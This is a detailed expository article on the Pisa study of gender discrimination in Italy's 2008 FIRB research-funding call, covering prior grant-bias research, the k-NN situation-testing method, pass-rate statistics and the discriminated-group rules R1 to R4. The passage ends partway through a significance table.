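# The Romei, Ruggieri and Turini study of gender discrimination in Italian research funding

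## How discrimination in grant decisions was studied before 2012

In 2012, Andrea Romei, Salvatore Ruggieri and Franco Turini, computer scientists at the University of Pisa, presented a first version of the Pisa study, their analysis of gender discrimination in Italian research funding. The full version, *Discrimination discovery in scientific project evaluation* (2013), covers 3,790 proposals to a national call for young scientists. In it, they looked for groups of proposals in which women fared worse than comparable men.

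The study is of interest mainly for its method. Earlier researchers usually tested whether women across a whole dataset of grant decisions did worse than men, other things being equal. The Pisa researchers wanted a procedure that would find the parts of the data where women did worse, without anyone having to guess them in advance, and they built it on a test already used in discrimination law. This kind of work is called discrimination discovery. It involves searching records of past decisions for groups of people who may have been treated worse because of a legally protected trait. The protected group is the people the law shields, in this case the women leading proposals.

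### The Swedish fellowships

Much of the argument about gender in grant review goes back to *Nepotism and sexism in peer-review*, a short paper in *Nature* by Christine Wennerås and Agnes Wold (1997) of Göteborg University. They wanted to know why women who applied to the Swedish Medical Research Council for postdoctoral fellowships succeeded less than half as often as men. The council refused to show them its reviewers' scores. They appealed, and in 1995 an administrative court ruled that the scores were official documents, open to anyone. This allowed them to study the actual evaluation sheets, which they believed nobody had done before for a large group of applicants.

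That year 62 men and 52 women competed for 20 fellowships. Sixteen men (26 percent) and four women (8 percent) won one. Five reviewers had marked each applicant from 0 to 4 on scientific competence, the proposal's relevance and the proposed methodology. The council multiplied each reviewer's three marks together and averaged the five products. Women trailed men by an average of 0.25 points or less on each mark, but multiplying the marks widened the gap, giving women an average final score of 13.8 against 17.0 for men.

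The widest gap was in the competence score, which should reflect an applicant's publication record. Wennerås and Wold therefore measured each applicant's productivity in six ways and fitted a regression for each measure. Three of the six models were statistically significant. The best fit came from "total impact", which adds up, over all of an applicant's papers, the average number of citations a year that a paper in the same journal receives. In that model, each impact point added 0.0033 to the competence score and being a man added 0.21, the equivalent of 64 impact points (95 percent confidence interval 35 to 93), or roughly three extra papers in *Nature* or *Science*. The average applicant had 40 impact points, so a woman needed about 104, or 2.6 times as many, to get the average man's score. Wennerås and Wold rounded this ratio in their famous claim that women had to be 2.5 times as productive.

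The ratio applies only to women competing with the average man. In the same model, a woman competing with a man who had 100 impact points would need 164, or 1.6 times as many. Applicants with ties to a committee member also gained 0.22 competence points, enough to offset the disadvantage of being a woman.

Wennerås and Wold's paper became one of the most cited in research evaluation, as Sandström and Thelwall (2026) point out in *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*. Ulf Sandström, a Swedish specialist in research evaluation, and a colleague published a reanalysis of the archived applications in 2025. Sandström reports in *Do women academics need to work 2.4 times harder to succeed?* (the title slightly misquotes the ratio) that the original calculations could be reproduced, but that the gender effect largely disappears once the model allows for differences among committees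 and fields. Wennerås and Wold had included committee and field in their regressions, but Sandström objects that they still counted productivity by the same measure in every field, although preclinical researchers published often in international journals and researchers in behavioural and social medicine often used national journals and report series.

Sandström (2024) makes a stronger claim in *Reproducibility*, the data record for the reanalysis, reporting errors in the 1997 dataset and, after normalisation, a disadvantage for men. A result that can vanish or change sign with the normalisation is weak evidence for a general claim about peer review, in either direction. This sensitivity is perhaps unsurprising with 114 applicants spread over 11 committees.

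### What other funders' records showed

Studies elsewhere, the larger of which Romei and colleagues review, mostly found no gap in approval rates. The research organisation RAND studied applications to three American funders from 2001 to 2003 and generally found no gender bias after controlling for factors such as age, degree and institution. Women received only 63 percent as much money as men from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), but RAND lacked some variables that might explain the difference. Ley and Hamilton examined more than 100,000 NIH applications from 1996 to 2007. They found that progressively fewer women applied at later career stages, but that the women and men who did apply had similar success rates. At the Australian Research Council, women led 15.2 percent of applications and the same share of funded ones. *Past Performance as Predictor of Successful Grant Applications*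 (2009), a case study of another research council, likewise found that women did not get lower referee scores than men with similar past performance.

Sandström and Martin Hällsten analysed the Swedish council's 2004 applications and reported the reverse of the earlier result, a small but significant advantage for women over men with the same competence score. Twelve years later, in *Correction to: Persistent nepotism in peer-review* (2020), they said that they had misread the interaction effects in their regression and so overestimated gender inequality. The published size of the women's advantage is therefore too large.

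Some results pointed the other way. A German biomedical foundation approved 7 percent of women's applications for doctoral fellowships and 16 percent of men's, and the gap remained significant after controlling for factors that included the reviewers' ratings. In Dutch data, averages concealed large differences between disciplines. Success rates ranged from 26 to 84 percent for women and from 46 to 76 percent for men. Women did very well in physics and mathematics and badly in biology and the earth sciences.

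*Gender differences in grant peer review* (2007), a meta-analysis by Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, is the best reason not to conclude from this literature that grant decisions were free of discrimination. It pooled 353,725 applications from 66 review procedures in 21 studies. Men's odds of approval (approvals divided by rejections) were on average 7 percent higher than women's. The paper's illustration overstates this gap. In it, each sex submits 50,000 applications and funders approve 26,000 from men and 24,000 from women, which makes men's odds 17 percent higher. With the same totals, a 7 percent difference in odds would give approval rates of about 50.8 percent for men and 49.2 percent for women.

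Bornmann and colleagues also found that the effect varied widely between procedures, and they call its cause unknown. One possible cause, known as Simpson's paradox, involves no unequal treatment. If women apply more often in fields with low success rates for everyone, the pooled figures will show a gap even if men and women do equally well within every field.

### One model for everybody

Regression is the usual tool for getting past raw success rates. For a review score the equation looks like this:

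score = α + β·woman + γ₁x₁ + γ₂x₂ + …

Here *woman* is 1 for a female applicant and 0 for a male one, and the *x*'s are control variables, such as age, field or number of publications. The analyst chooses the coefficients that bring the predicted scores closest to the actual ones. β is then the expected difference in score between a woman and a man who match on every control. For a yes-or-no decision, analysts use logistic regression, which replaces the score with the logarithm of the odds of success. In that case e^β is a woman's odds of success divided by those of a man with the same controls.

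β picks up whatever still separates the women from the men once the controls are in, and that need not be discrimination. Suppose reviewers reward time spent in a foreign laboratory, fewer of the women have spent it, and the data do not record it. The model will charge the difference to gender. This is omitted-variable bias, the error that arises when a factor that affected the decision is missing from the data. It can also run in the opposite direction. If the women who apply have stronger proposals in some respect that nobody wrote down, equal success rates will hide worse treatment, and the reassuring studies are as exposed to this as the alarming ones.

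Romei and colleagues acknowledge the problem and raise another. A single model of a whole dataset estimates an average effect, so a small group can be treated very badly with little change to the average. They give the example of a bank in which one branch discriminates against a local minority. To illustrate with invented numbers, if the bank had 100 branches with 100 minority applicants each, 99 branches might refuse 30 percent of them while the remaining branch refused 60 percent. The minority's refusal rate across the bank would then be 30.3 percent, only 0.3 percentage points higher than without the discrimination, which is too little to notice.

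Regression can detect that branch if the analyst refits the model on the branch's own records, but the analyst must already suspect the branch. Romei, Ruggieri and Turini wanted a search because the relevant group might be any combination of field, age, budget and region, which gives far too many candidates to think of one by one. A single regression is enough where discrimination is spread evenly, but they largely assume that it is often concentrated in such groups.

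### Four measures from a two-by-two table

To search many groups for discrimination, analysts compute a number for each one. They start from a table with rows for the protected group and everyone else, and columns for refusals and awards. The share of the protected group that the funder refuses is *p₁*, and the share of the others it refuses is *p₂*. For example, if 100 women and 100 men apply, and the funder refuses 90 of the women and 80 of the men, then *p₁* = 0.90 and *p₂* = 0.80. The last column shows the results of the same formulas for the Swedish fellowships of 1995.

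| Measure | Formula | Invented call | Swedish fellowships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk difference | p₁ − p₂ | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Risk ratio | p₁ / p₂ | 1.125 | 1.24 |
| Relative chance | (1 − p₁) / (1 − p₂) | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Odds ratio | p₁(1 − p₂) / (p₂(1 − p₁)) | 2.25 | 4.17 |

The choice of measure matters a lot when a funder rejects nearly everyone. In the invented call, the risk ratio is close to 1, which looks harmless, but the relative chance is one half, meaning a woman is half as likely as a man to get the money. The odds ratio equals the risk ratio divided by the relative chance, so it depends on both. Here it compares the odds of refusal, so values above 1 are bad for women. American employment guidelines use the relative chance. Under their "four-fifths rule", a selection rate for one group below 80 percent of another's is prima facie evidence of adverse impact, meaning evidence that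 would establish a legal claim unless rebutted.

### Mining for rules

Ruggieri and Turini, who later worked on the Pisa study, and their colleague Dino Pedreschi used measures of this kind to search databases for possible discrimination in *Discrimination-aware data mining* (2008). They worked with classification rules, statements of the form "if these conditions hold, the decision is usually this", which standard software can extract in bulk from a database. A rule of interest combines a protected group, a context and a refusal, for example "if the applicant is black and the loan is for a new car, credit is usually denied". The analyst then checks how far the refusal rate of black applicants exceeds that of everyone else who wanted a loan for a new car. Because the software proposes the contexts, the analyst doesn't have to suspect car loans beforehand.

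The 2008 paper also showed that deleting the protected trait from the data does not guarantee fair rules. In a segregated city, a harmless-looking rule about postcodes can amount to a rule about race when combined with knowledge of who lives where, as in the old practice of redlining.

Romei and colleagues describe a serious weakness in this approach. Within a context, it compares everyone in the protected group with everyone outside it, and the two groups may differ in ways that a lender or funder may lawfully consider. The black applicants for car loans, for example, might have had lower or higher incomes than the other applicants. Lawful decisions can therefore produce a large risk difference, and the method returns too many rules, which someone has to screen for innocent explanations.

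### Situation testing, in law and in a database

Lawyers use situation testing to make the comparison fairer. Investigators send pairs of people, called testers, to apply for the same job or try to enter the same nightclub. They select and train each pair to appear equally qualified, so that the only difference between the two is a trait such as race or sex. If the outcomes differ significantly, the investigators have prima facie evidence of discrimination.

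Researchers cannot send testers into a funding round that is already over, so Luong, Ruggieri and Turini (2011), in *k-NN as an implementation of situation testing for discrimination discovery and prevention*, proposed searching the records for people who could stand in for them. Their algorithm starts with a member of the protected group who was refused and might complain, then finds similar people in the records. For a woman's proposal *r*, it works as follows.

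1. Measure the distance from *r* to the other proposals, using only characteristics that may lawfully affect the decision. Gender and the decision itself stay out. Each numerical characteristic becomes a z-score, its distance from the average in standard deviations, and the absolute differences in z-scores add up. For categories such as field or region, the distance is the share that do not match.
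2. Take the *k* nearest proposals led by women and the *k* nearest led by men. These 2*k* proposals play the part of the testers.
3. Compute the share of refusals among the women's proposals, *p₁*, and among the men's, *p₂*. The result is diff(*r*) = *p₁* − *p₂*, a risk difference for the surroundings of one proposal.
4. If diff(*r*) reaches a threshold *t*, fixed in advance, give *r* the label "discriminated".
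5. After doing this for every refused woman, train a classifier, such as a decision tree or a set of rules, on all the women's proposals to predict who carries the label.

Suppose the standard deviation is 3 years for age and 10 for publications. If a proposal's leader is 3 years older than the leader of *r* and has 5 more publications, the proposal's numerical distance from *r* is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. If it matches *r* on field but not on region, half of the categories differ.

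Now take four invented women, all refused, with *k* = 4 and *t* = 0.3.

| Proposal | Field | Budget | Refused among 4 nearest women | Refused among 4 nearest men | diff | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Chemistry | High | 4 | 2 | 0.50 | Discriminated |
| B | Chemistry | High | 3 | 1 | 0.50 | Discriminated |
| C | Chemistry | Low | 3 | 3 | 0 | None |
| D | History | High | 2 | 3 | −0.25 | None |

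C gets no label because men with similar proposals failed just as often. Among the proposals most similar to D's, the men did slightly worse than the women. A classifier trained on these rows would produce the description "chemistry and high budget". The method is meant to find contexts like this one, which nobody named beforehand, and describe them in terms a lawyer can read. Unlike the 2008 rules, this description covers only women whose closest male counterparts did better.

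The example also shows how coarse the measure is when *k* is small. With four neighbours on each side, diff changes in steps of 0.25, so if one more of the men near B had been refused, B's diff would have dropped to 0.25 and B would have lost its label. A large *k* makes diff less sensitive to single decisions but brings in proposals that hardly resemble *r*, and if *k* is large enough to include every proposal, every woman gets the same diff. There is no formula for choosing *k*, so Romei and colleagues advise trying several values and looking at the spread of the results.

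Omitted variables are also still a problem. The algorithm can match people only on what the database contains, whereas an investigator can coach two testers until they match. If reviewers reacted to something outside the database, the nearest men may not be comparable, and a high diff will reflect the missing factor. Until the Pisa study, experiments in discrimination discovery had used general-purpose datasets, such as the German credit records on which Pedreschi and colleagues tested their rules. Data from an actual funding call, with reviewers' scores and the sex of every principal investigator (the researcher leading a proposal), were a harder test.

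## The 2008 Italian call and its results by gender

On 19 December 2008, Italy's Ministry of Education, University and Research (MIUR) opened the "Future in Research" call for proposals, funded by its basic research fund, FIRB. According to Unimore's *Bando FIRB* (2008), a circular to staff of the University of Modena and Reggio Emilia, the ministry wanted to bring a new generation into universities and public research institutes and to support promising scientists already there. The call offered up to 50 million euros, including at least 20 million for program P1. Projects had to last at least three years and cost between 300,000 and 2 million euros.

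P1 was for people with a doctorate but no permanent post at an Italian university or a research institute under the ministry. Winners got a contract of at least three years. P2 was for researchers and lecturers who already had a permanent post. On the day of the call, P1 applicants had to be under 33 and P2 applicants under 39, as the University of Pisa's *Faq Bando Firb "Futuro in ricerca"* explained to its staff. (Romei and colleagues give the limits as "at most 33" and "at most 39", a year too high.)

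Far more people applied than the ministry had expected. MIUR counted 3,792 proposals, 1,804 in P1 and 1,988 in P2, in its notice to applicants, *Programma "Futuro in Ricerca"*. Applicants requested about 2.9 billion euros in total, 58 times the budget. Nearly 45 percent of the proposals came from the physical sciences and engineering, about 30 percent from the life sciences and the rest from the social sciences and humanities. The Pisa dataset has two fewer P2 proposals, a negligible difference.

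### Forty out of forty

In the first stage, reviewers scored each proposal on four criteria:

- scientific relevance, from 0 to 8
- impact, from 0 to 7
- scientific and technical value, from 0 to 15
- quality of the partnership, from 0 to 10

Only proposals that scored the maximum 40 points went on to the second stage. There a panel of national experts interviewed the PI and decided whether to fund the project, fund it if more money became available, or reject it. No more money became available, so Romei and colleagues count the conditional approvals as rejections.

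Romei, Ruggieri and Turini describe the first stage as a "blind peer-review", probably because the ministry promised the reviewers anonymity. The reviewers knew whose proposal they were reading and could usually tell whether a man or a woman was leading the project, because, according to the paper, they had the PI's curriculum vitae and list of publications. The application form, MIUR's *Progetto di ricerca* (2009), also asked for the PI's name and date of birth near the top, and a notice at the end named the scientific referees among those who could consult the data. In its answers to applicants' questions, MIUR agreed that the assessment would rest only on the proposers' CVs, which is hard to reconcile with four scores that are mostly about the project.

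Maurino (2010) criticized the process in *La ricerca nella nebbia* ("Research in the fog"), an article for the Italian policy website lavoce.info. Maurino wrote that each proposal had only one reviewer, often an Italian, while European calls normally use three. He added that many proposals were rejected with scores of 39 out of 40, and that some assessments looked hasty or superficial. Maurino also objected that the ministry appointed the evaluation committee and set the criteria's weights only after applicants had submitted their proposals.

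MIUR's own documents support parts of this. Its slides for applicants, *Futuro in ricerca*, confirm that the committee had yet to decide the weights. The rules of the next call, MIUR's *Decreto Direttoriale 27 settembre 2010 n. 584/ric* (2010), offered a three-point bonus to proposals from PIs or unit leaders who had scored 38 or more out of 40 in 2008 without winning a grant. This is indirect evidence of the near misses, since the existence of such a rule suggests that it applied to more than a handful of people.

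It is harder to confirm that each proposal had only one reviewer. According to the slides, each scientific field would have several experts, but this doesn't mean that each proposal would, and the notice to applicants gives no number per proposal. The 2010 rules required two independent reviewers for every project and a third if they disagreed. That would make sense as a correction, but it doesn't prove what happened in 2008. Romei and colleagues' list of variables has one score per criterion, "assigned by the peer-reviewer", in the singular. All of this fits Maurino's account, though none of it is an official statement.

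If Maurino is right, getting an interview depended on full marks from a single reviewer, and some reviewers rarely give full marks. If strict reviewers happened to work in fields where many women applied, women's pass rate would drop even if each reviewer treated men and women alike. A prejudiced reviewer could also end a woman's chances by taking off one point, with no second reviewer to disagree. Both explanations would produce similar totals. An analyst could distinguish them by comparing men and women assessed by the same reviewer, but no table in the Pisa database identifies the reviewer.

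### What the database recorded

The researchers received the proposals and results as an anonymised database, which they turned into a single table with one row per proposal. It has four groups of variables:

| Group | Main variables |
|---|---|
| Investigators | The PI's gender, age, academic title, number of publications and average number of authors per publication; region, city and type of institution; number of women among the principal and associate investigators |
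| Costs | Total cost and grant requested; number and cost of young researchers to be hired; number and cost of "good reputation" researchers invited from abroad |
| Research area | Program P1 or P2; up to three fields from the European Research Council's classification, each at three levels of detail |
| Results | The four scores, the outcome of each stage, and the grant awarded |

The largest gap in the data concerns scientific quality. The Pisa table has no citation figures of the kind Wennerås and Wold used, only a count of papers. That count is doubtful because the application form asked PIs for their "most significant" publications, preferably at least three and relevant to the project, so a PI who listed 12 may have written many more. Romei and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked accurate measures of productivity and of applicants' professional networks, and could not add them because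 the data were anonymous. Networks matter because a well-connected applicant may find stronger partners, and the partnership was worth a quarter of the marks.

### Pass rates

Women submitted 51 percent of the proposals in P1 and 40 percent of those in P2. They did worse than men at both stages of both programs.

| Stage | Women who passed | Men who passed | Women's rate | Men's rate | Risk difference | Relative chance |
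|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 peer review | 31 of 923 | 43 of 881 | 3.4% | 4.9% | 1.5 points | 0.69 |
| P1 interview | 17 of 31 | 25 of 43 | 54.8% | 58.1% | 3.3 points | 0.94 |
| P2 peer review | 31 of 792 | 100 of 1,194 | 3.9% | 8.4% | 4.5 points | 0.46 |
| P2 interview | 12 of 31 | 51 of 100 | 38.7% | 51.0% | 12.3 points | 0.76 |

These counts closely match other sources. The funded projects total 105, the number Maurino gives. For P2, the University of Udine's *Programma "Futuro in ricerca" bando Firb 2008* lists 63 funded projects, as in the table, but 130 interviews instead of 131.

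The choice of measure matters most for peer review in P2. Reviewers turned down 96.1 percent of the women and 91.6 percent of the men, a risk difference of 4.5 points. Because only 8.4 percent of the men passed, the difference could not have exceeded 8.4 points even if every woman had failed. Measured by relative chance, women were only 46 percent as likely as men to pass. If women had passed at the men's rate, about 66 would have reached the interview instead of 31. Both programs fail the American four-fifths rule at this stage, although the gap in P1 is small enough to be due to chance.

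The demand for a perfect score probably made the ratio more extreme, because a moderate difference in average scores, whatever its cause, can produce a very large relative difference in pass rates when only the few proposals at the top pass. Suppose, for illustration, that reviewers' opinions of proposals follow a bell curve and that every proposal above a fixed point gets full marks. The P2 pass rates would then correspond to a difference of 0.38 standard deviations between the average man's proposal and the average woman's. With the same difference but a bar low enough for half of the men to pass, 35 percent of the women would have passed, which is 70 percent of the men's rate.

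At the interview stage, the gender gap in P1 was negligible. The P2 gap looks larger, but only 31 women were interviewed, and four more awards to women would have closed it. Over both stages, 1.5 percent of the women who applied to P2 won a grant, compared with 4.3 percent of the men.

The gap might reflect differences between the male and female applicants. Men listed somewhat more publications in both programs. In P2, about 48 percent of men had more than 20, compared with 37 percent of women. Women asked for slightly less money, and their projects cost 980,000 euros on average, compared with 1,080,000 for men's. The age distributions were almost the same. Romei and colleagues draw no conclusion from these comparisons because each looks at only one characteristic at a time.

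### The same data in a regression

Before starting their search, the researchers ran a logistic regression for each program, as an economist would have done. The outcome was passing peer review. The controls were the PI's age, number of publications and average number of co-authors, the region and type of institution, the costs, the number of women investigators and the broad research area.

In P1 the coefficient for women was −0.33, which multiplies the odds of passing by e^−0.33 = 0.72, but it was not statistically significant. In P2 the coefficient was −0.87, which multiplies the odds by 0.42, and it was significant at the 99 percent level. The published standard errors (0.39 and 0.30, ignoring a stray minus sign in front of the first) imply 95 percent confidence intervals for these multipliers of roughly 0.33 to 1.54 in P1 and 0.23 to 0.75 in P2. The P2 data therefore clearly show a gap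 between women and men, while the P1 data are compatible with anything from a severe disadvantage for women to a moderate advantage.

The controls explain very little of the gender gap. Without them, women's odds of passing were 0.68 times men's in P1 and 0.45 times in P2, close to the adjusted figures. The coefficients for publications are near zero, so in this model men's longer publication lists do not account for their success. Apart from gender in P2, the only significant predictor of passing is the number of young researchers to be hired, also in P2, where each additional one multiplied the odds by about 0.57. Reviewers presumably had reasons for giving one proposal 40 points and another 35, but the recorded variables capture few of them, so the results are not strong evidence of unequal treatment.

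Some controls are also cruder than the data allowed. The models distinguish only three research areas, so mathematics and engineering count as the same field, although the database has 25 areas at the next level down. The models also omit academic title. If the men in P2 held senior posts more often, or worked in fields with more generous reviewers, the coefficient for women would include the effect of those differences. However, finer controls would have been hard to fit because only 74 proposals passed in P1 and 131 in P2. Each model already had 20 coefficients, and a common rule of thumb is to have about ten successes per coefficient.

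The number of women investigators is an awkward control because it may itself reflect some of the discrimination the model is meant to measure. Romei and colleagues point this out, and conclude from its small coefficient that any bias was mainly against the PI rather than the other investigators. By their definition, though, the number includes the PI, so replacing a man with a woman as PI while keeping the same colleagues changes two variables at once. If they entered the number as a plain count, the combined effect in P2 is −0.87 + 0.12 = −0.75, and a woman's odds are 0.47 times a man's instead of 0.42. This correction is small and doesn't change the main result.

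### Was age tested too?

The call limited applicants by age, and the researchers used age as a control variable, but they did not test it as a ground of discrimination. Their 2013 paper mentions age among the traits that the law protects, and suggests young people as a group that other users of the method might examine. In the case study, the protected group is women, and the only other possible ground the researchers explored was working at an institution in southern Italy.

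The age coefficients in the regressions are close to zero (−0.03 per year in P1 and 0.01 in P2), but they are weak evidence about age discrimination in the call. The people most obviously disadvantaged by their age were those over the limit, who could not apply and are not in the data. According to the ministry's slides, the call gave no preference to younger coordinators among those who could apply.

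*Discovering Gender Discrimination in Project Funding* (Romei, Ruggieri and Turini, 2012), the workshop version, probably did not test age either. Its title mentions only gender, and the 2013 paper describes it as a preliminary version of the same results.

### Why the search left out the interviews

Romei and colleagues looked for groups of disadvantaged women only among the peer-review decisions, partly because there were just 205 interviews, too few to give a reliable result for any group. They also expected to find more in peer review because the gender differences there were larger. The differences were larger in relative chance but not in risk difference, which in P2 was 12.3 points at the interview and 4.5 in peer review. This choice is also a reason for some caution about the results, because searching where the gap is widest is more likely to turn up striking groups, including some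 produced by chance.

Their main reason was omitted-variable bias. The panel met the PIs in person, and its verdicts could depend on how well they spoke, how motivated they seemed or how they answered questions, none of which the database records. If Maurino's complaint that the interviews did not go into the merits of the projects is accurate, the recorded variables are even less useful for explaining the panel's choices.

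The dataset does not measure the quality of the written proposals, which peer reviewers had when they scored scientific value. The application form allowed 16,000 characters each for the description of the research, its objectives and its scientific background. Romei and colleagues are therefore too generous in considering their variables adequate for peer review on the grounds that the reviewers worked from documents and the database covers roughly what those documents contained.

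## The search for groups of proposals in which women did worse

Romei and colleagues searched the two programs separately because each had its own budget. They started with the women whose proposals had failed at peer review, 892 in P1 and 761 in P2, and applied the 2011 matching algorithm. For each woman, the algorithm calculates a diff, which is the rejection rate of the *k* most similar proposals led by women minus that of the *k* most similar led by men.

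Romei, Ruggieri and Turini tried *k* = 4, 8, 16 and 32 and chose 8, without giving a particular reason. With *k* = 8, each woman's neighbourhood contains 16 proposals, less than 1 percent of her program. They measured the distance between proposals using every recorded characteristic except the PI's gender and the results. One of these characteristics was the number of women investigators, including the PI, so on that count a woman leading an otherwise male team is closer to a man with one female colleague than to a man with none.

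Romei and colleagues first used diff to examine two side questions in P2. They counted anything below full marks on a criterion as a failure, and found the most bias in the score for impact. They also found that women did somewhat worse than PIs from southern Italy, but that women from the South did no worse than women in general. They present both results as curves, without a significance test, so the results are only suggestive.

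### What the label means

The label "discriminated" depends on the threshold set for diff. Some laws and courts have accepted a difference of 5 percentage points as prima facie evidence, and Romei and colleagues chose 10 points to be stricter. Both thresholds pick out the same women, because with eight neighbours on each side, diff moves in steps of 0.125. A woman gets the label if more men than women passed among her neighbours.

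By this standard, 26 percent of the rejected women in P1 and 38 percent in P2 were "discriminated". The paper doesn't work out how many labels chance alone would produce, but the calculation is simple. (It is not the only one below that is missing from the paper: the exact tests, the baselines for the classifiers and the corrected figures for R4 are also new calculations.)

Suppose that the neighbours are a random draw from the program and that men and women have the same chance of passing. The numbers of successful men and women among the neighbours, *M* and *W*, then follow the same binomial distribution, and the probability of a label is

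P(*M* > *W*) = (1 − P(*M* = *W*)) / 2

In P1, 4.1 percent of all proposals passed. The probability of a tie is 57 percent, usually because nobody on either side passed, and the probability of receiving the label is 21 percent. In P2, where 6.6 percent passed, the probability of receiving the label is 28 percent. The same calculation with the actual pass rates of men and women comes very close to the study's results.

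| Share of rejected women with the label | P1 | P2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random neighbours, equal pass rates | 21% | 28% |
| Random neighbours, actual pass rates | 26% | 40% |
| The study's neighbours | 26% | 38% |

Most of the labels would exist even if reviewers had passed men and women at the same rate. The remaining labels are roughly as many as the known gap in pass rates would produce without any matching. The percentages add no further evidence of discrimination, although the matching could still have affected which women got the label.

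A later version of the method, in Alvarez and Ruggieri's *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2025), is stricter. It puts a one-sided confidence interval around each person's difference and counts the difference as statistically significant only if the whole interval lies above the accepted level, normally zero. With eight neighbours on each side and no successful women among them, the formula at the 95 percent level would require three successful men, while the Pisa label required one.

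### From labels to rules

Romei and colleagues then trained classifiers to predict which women had the label. They used learning programs including RIPPER and PART, which produce lists of if-then rules, and C4.5, which produces decision trees. They varied the set of characteristics the programs could use and the penalty for missing a labelled woman. They measured performance with tenfold cross-validation, which repeatedly fits a model to nine tenths of the data and tests it on the remaining tenth.

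The most accurate model was a decision tree that classified 82 percent of the women correctly in P1 and 75 percent in P2. Labeling none of them would have been correct for 74 and 62 percent. But the tree had 2,051 end branches in P1 and 4,645 in P2, far more than there were women. Romei and colleagues considered it impractical for a legal expert to check, so they looked for a few short rules that a court could read. *A KDD Process for Discrimination Discovery*, Ruggieri and Turini's later summary of the approach, also recommends giving up some accuracy for simplicity.

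The RIPPER rule lists classified only 45 to 54 percent of the women correctly, worse than flagging nobody, because they flagged far too many. A fairer measure for such models is the F-measure, which combines precision (the share of flagged women who have the label) with recall (the share of labelled women the model flags). In P2 the RIPPER lists scored 0.56 to 0.58, while flagging every woman would have scored 0.55. The improvement over flagging every woman was larger in P1, where the lists scored 0.49 to 0.52 against 0.41. A list that performs poorly overall can still contain a good rule.

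Even if a classifier predicted the label accurately, that would not be evidence of discrimination, because similar women share neighbours. In P1, each man is on average one of the eight nearest men to about eight rejected women. One man's success can therefore give a whole cluster of women the label, and a classifier can learn to recognise that cluster regardless of why he succeeded.

### The four groups

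Romei and colleagues selected four rules, R1 to R4, from the ten best models. They ranked candidate rules partly by numerical measures, including average diff and the odds ratio, and partly by how readable they were and whether they fitted known stereotypes.

| Rule | Conditions | Women who passed | Men who passed | Average diff | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (P1) | Life sciences; at least two young researchers to be hired, costing €244,000 or more; PI has at most 12 publications, with 8.4 or more authors on average | 0 of 25 | 2 of 8 | 0.165 | 11.14 |
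| R2 (P2) | Physical and analytical chemistry; total cost €1,358,000 or more; PI aged 35 or under | 0 of 11 | 2 of 9 | 0.194 | 4.50 |
| R3 (P1) | Young researchers costing €187,000 or more; invited foreign researchers costing €70,000 or more | 0 of 14 | 4 of 16 | 0.161 | 5.77 |
| R4 (P2) | PI aged 32 or under; grant request of €310,000 or more | 1 of 70 | 16 of 131 | 0.07 | 9.6 |

The odds ratios compare women's odds of rejection with men's. In R1 no woman passed, so the women's odds are 25 to 0 and the ratio is infinite. To get a finite number, Romei and colleagues added 1 to each cell of the table, which makes the women's odds 26/1, the men's 7/3 and the ratio 11.14. Adding 0.5 instead of 1 would give 19.6, so the result depends heavily on the number added. For R4 they printed the uncorrected ratio, (69/1) ÷ (115/16) = 9.6. The correction used for the other three rules would reduce it to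 5.1 and move R4 from second place to third.

All 25 women in R1 had the label. Romei and colleagues suggest that when an ambitious project had a leader with few publications and many co-authors, reviewers could not tell how much the leader had contributed and relied on a stereotype about women. Economists call this statistical discrimination, as opposed to discrimination out of dislike. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on the success of two men. Long author lists are also normal in some branches of the life sciences, so the condition on co-authors may partly identify a specialty.

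Romei and colleagues offer no such explanation for R2, and they have doubts about R3. Compared with the men, the women in R3 tended to spend more on invited senior researchers relative to young ones. Since the call was meant to bring young people into research, reviewers might have marked these proposals down for a lawful reason. The call set no limit on the proportion, so they leave the question to legal argument. R3 also shows a weakness in the matching. The distance combines more than 20 characteristics, so a woman's nearest men can resemble her in most respects but differ in the one that mattered to the reviewer.

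R4 is by far the largest group, with a tenth of all P2 proposals. It is better described as the youngest PIs in P2 than as younger women who ask for a medium to high grant, against whom Romei and colleagues see bias. Its minimum request of €310,000 excludes only small requests, since the average in the whole call was about €765,000. About half of R4's rejected women had the label, compared with 38 percent in P2 as a whole, and its average diff is below the study's threshold of 0.10.

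### Why ordinary regression failed

To validate the groups, Romei and colleagues fitted a separate logistic regression to each, with passing peer review as the outcome. Ordinary logistic regression picks the coefficients that make the observed results most likely. When no woman in a group has passed, a more negative coefficient for women always fits slightly better, so the best estimate is minus infinity. Statisticians call this separation. Van Smeden, de Groot and colleagues (2016) explain in *No rationale for 1 variable per 10 events criterion* that software may then stop at an arbitrary value, and different programs can give quite different answers.

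Firth regression avoids this by maximising a penalised version of the log-likelihood ℓ(β):

ℓ(β) + ½ log |I(β)|

I(β) is the information matrix, which measures how precisely the data determine the coefficients. The penalty grows as coefficients become extreme, so the estimates stay finite. In a two-by-two table, the method is equivalent to adding 0.5 to each cell (Puhr, Heinze and colleagues, 2021, *Firth's logistic regression with rare events*). For R1 with gender as the only variable, this would make a woman's odds of passing (0.5/25.5) ÷ (2.5/6.5) = 0.05 times a man's.

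With control variables included, Romei and colleagues estimated a woman's odds of passing at 0.19 times a man's in R1, 0.25 in R2, 0.42 in R3 and 0.30 in R4. They say they needed Firth's method because no woman had passed in any of the four groups. But by their own count one woman passed in R4, so separation by gender was not a problem there, although Firth's method is still a sensible choice when passes are so rare.

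Firth's method cannot make up for a lack of data. Puhr and colleagues show that it works as if it added (*p* + 1)/2 artificial successes to the data, where *p* is the number of explanatory variables. The R1 model has at least 13 variables, so the method in effect adds at least seven artificial successes to the two real ones. Van Smeden and colleagues found Firth's estimates nearly unbiased in their main simulations and consider the evidence for the usual rule of ten successes per variable weak. But they simulated only cases with four or more successes per variable, and R1 has about 0.15.

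### Are the groups statistically significant?

Romei and colleagues report that the coefficient for women is significant at the 90 percent level in R1 (p < 0.10), the 95 percent level in R2 (p < 0.05) and the 99 percent level in R4 (p < 0.01), but not significant in R3. The p-value, p, is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if gender made no difference. The third column below gives p-values calculated in the usual way, from the coefficient divided by its standard error. The last column gives p-values from Fisher's exact test on the counts, which ignores the control variables.

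| Rule | Coefficient (standard error) | p-value from these (two-sided) | Level claimed | Exact p-value (one-sided) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | −1.64 (1.40) | 0.24 | 90% | 0.05 |
| R2 | −1.37 (1.38) | 0.32 | 95% | 0.19 |
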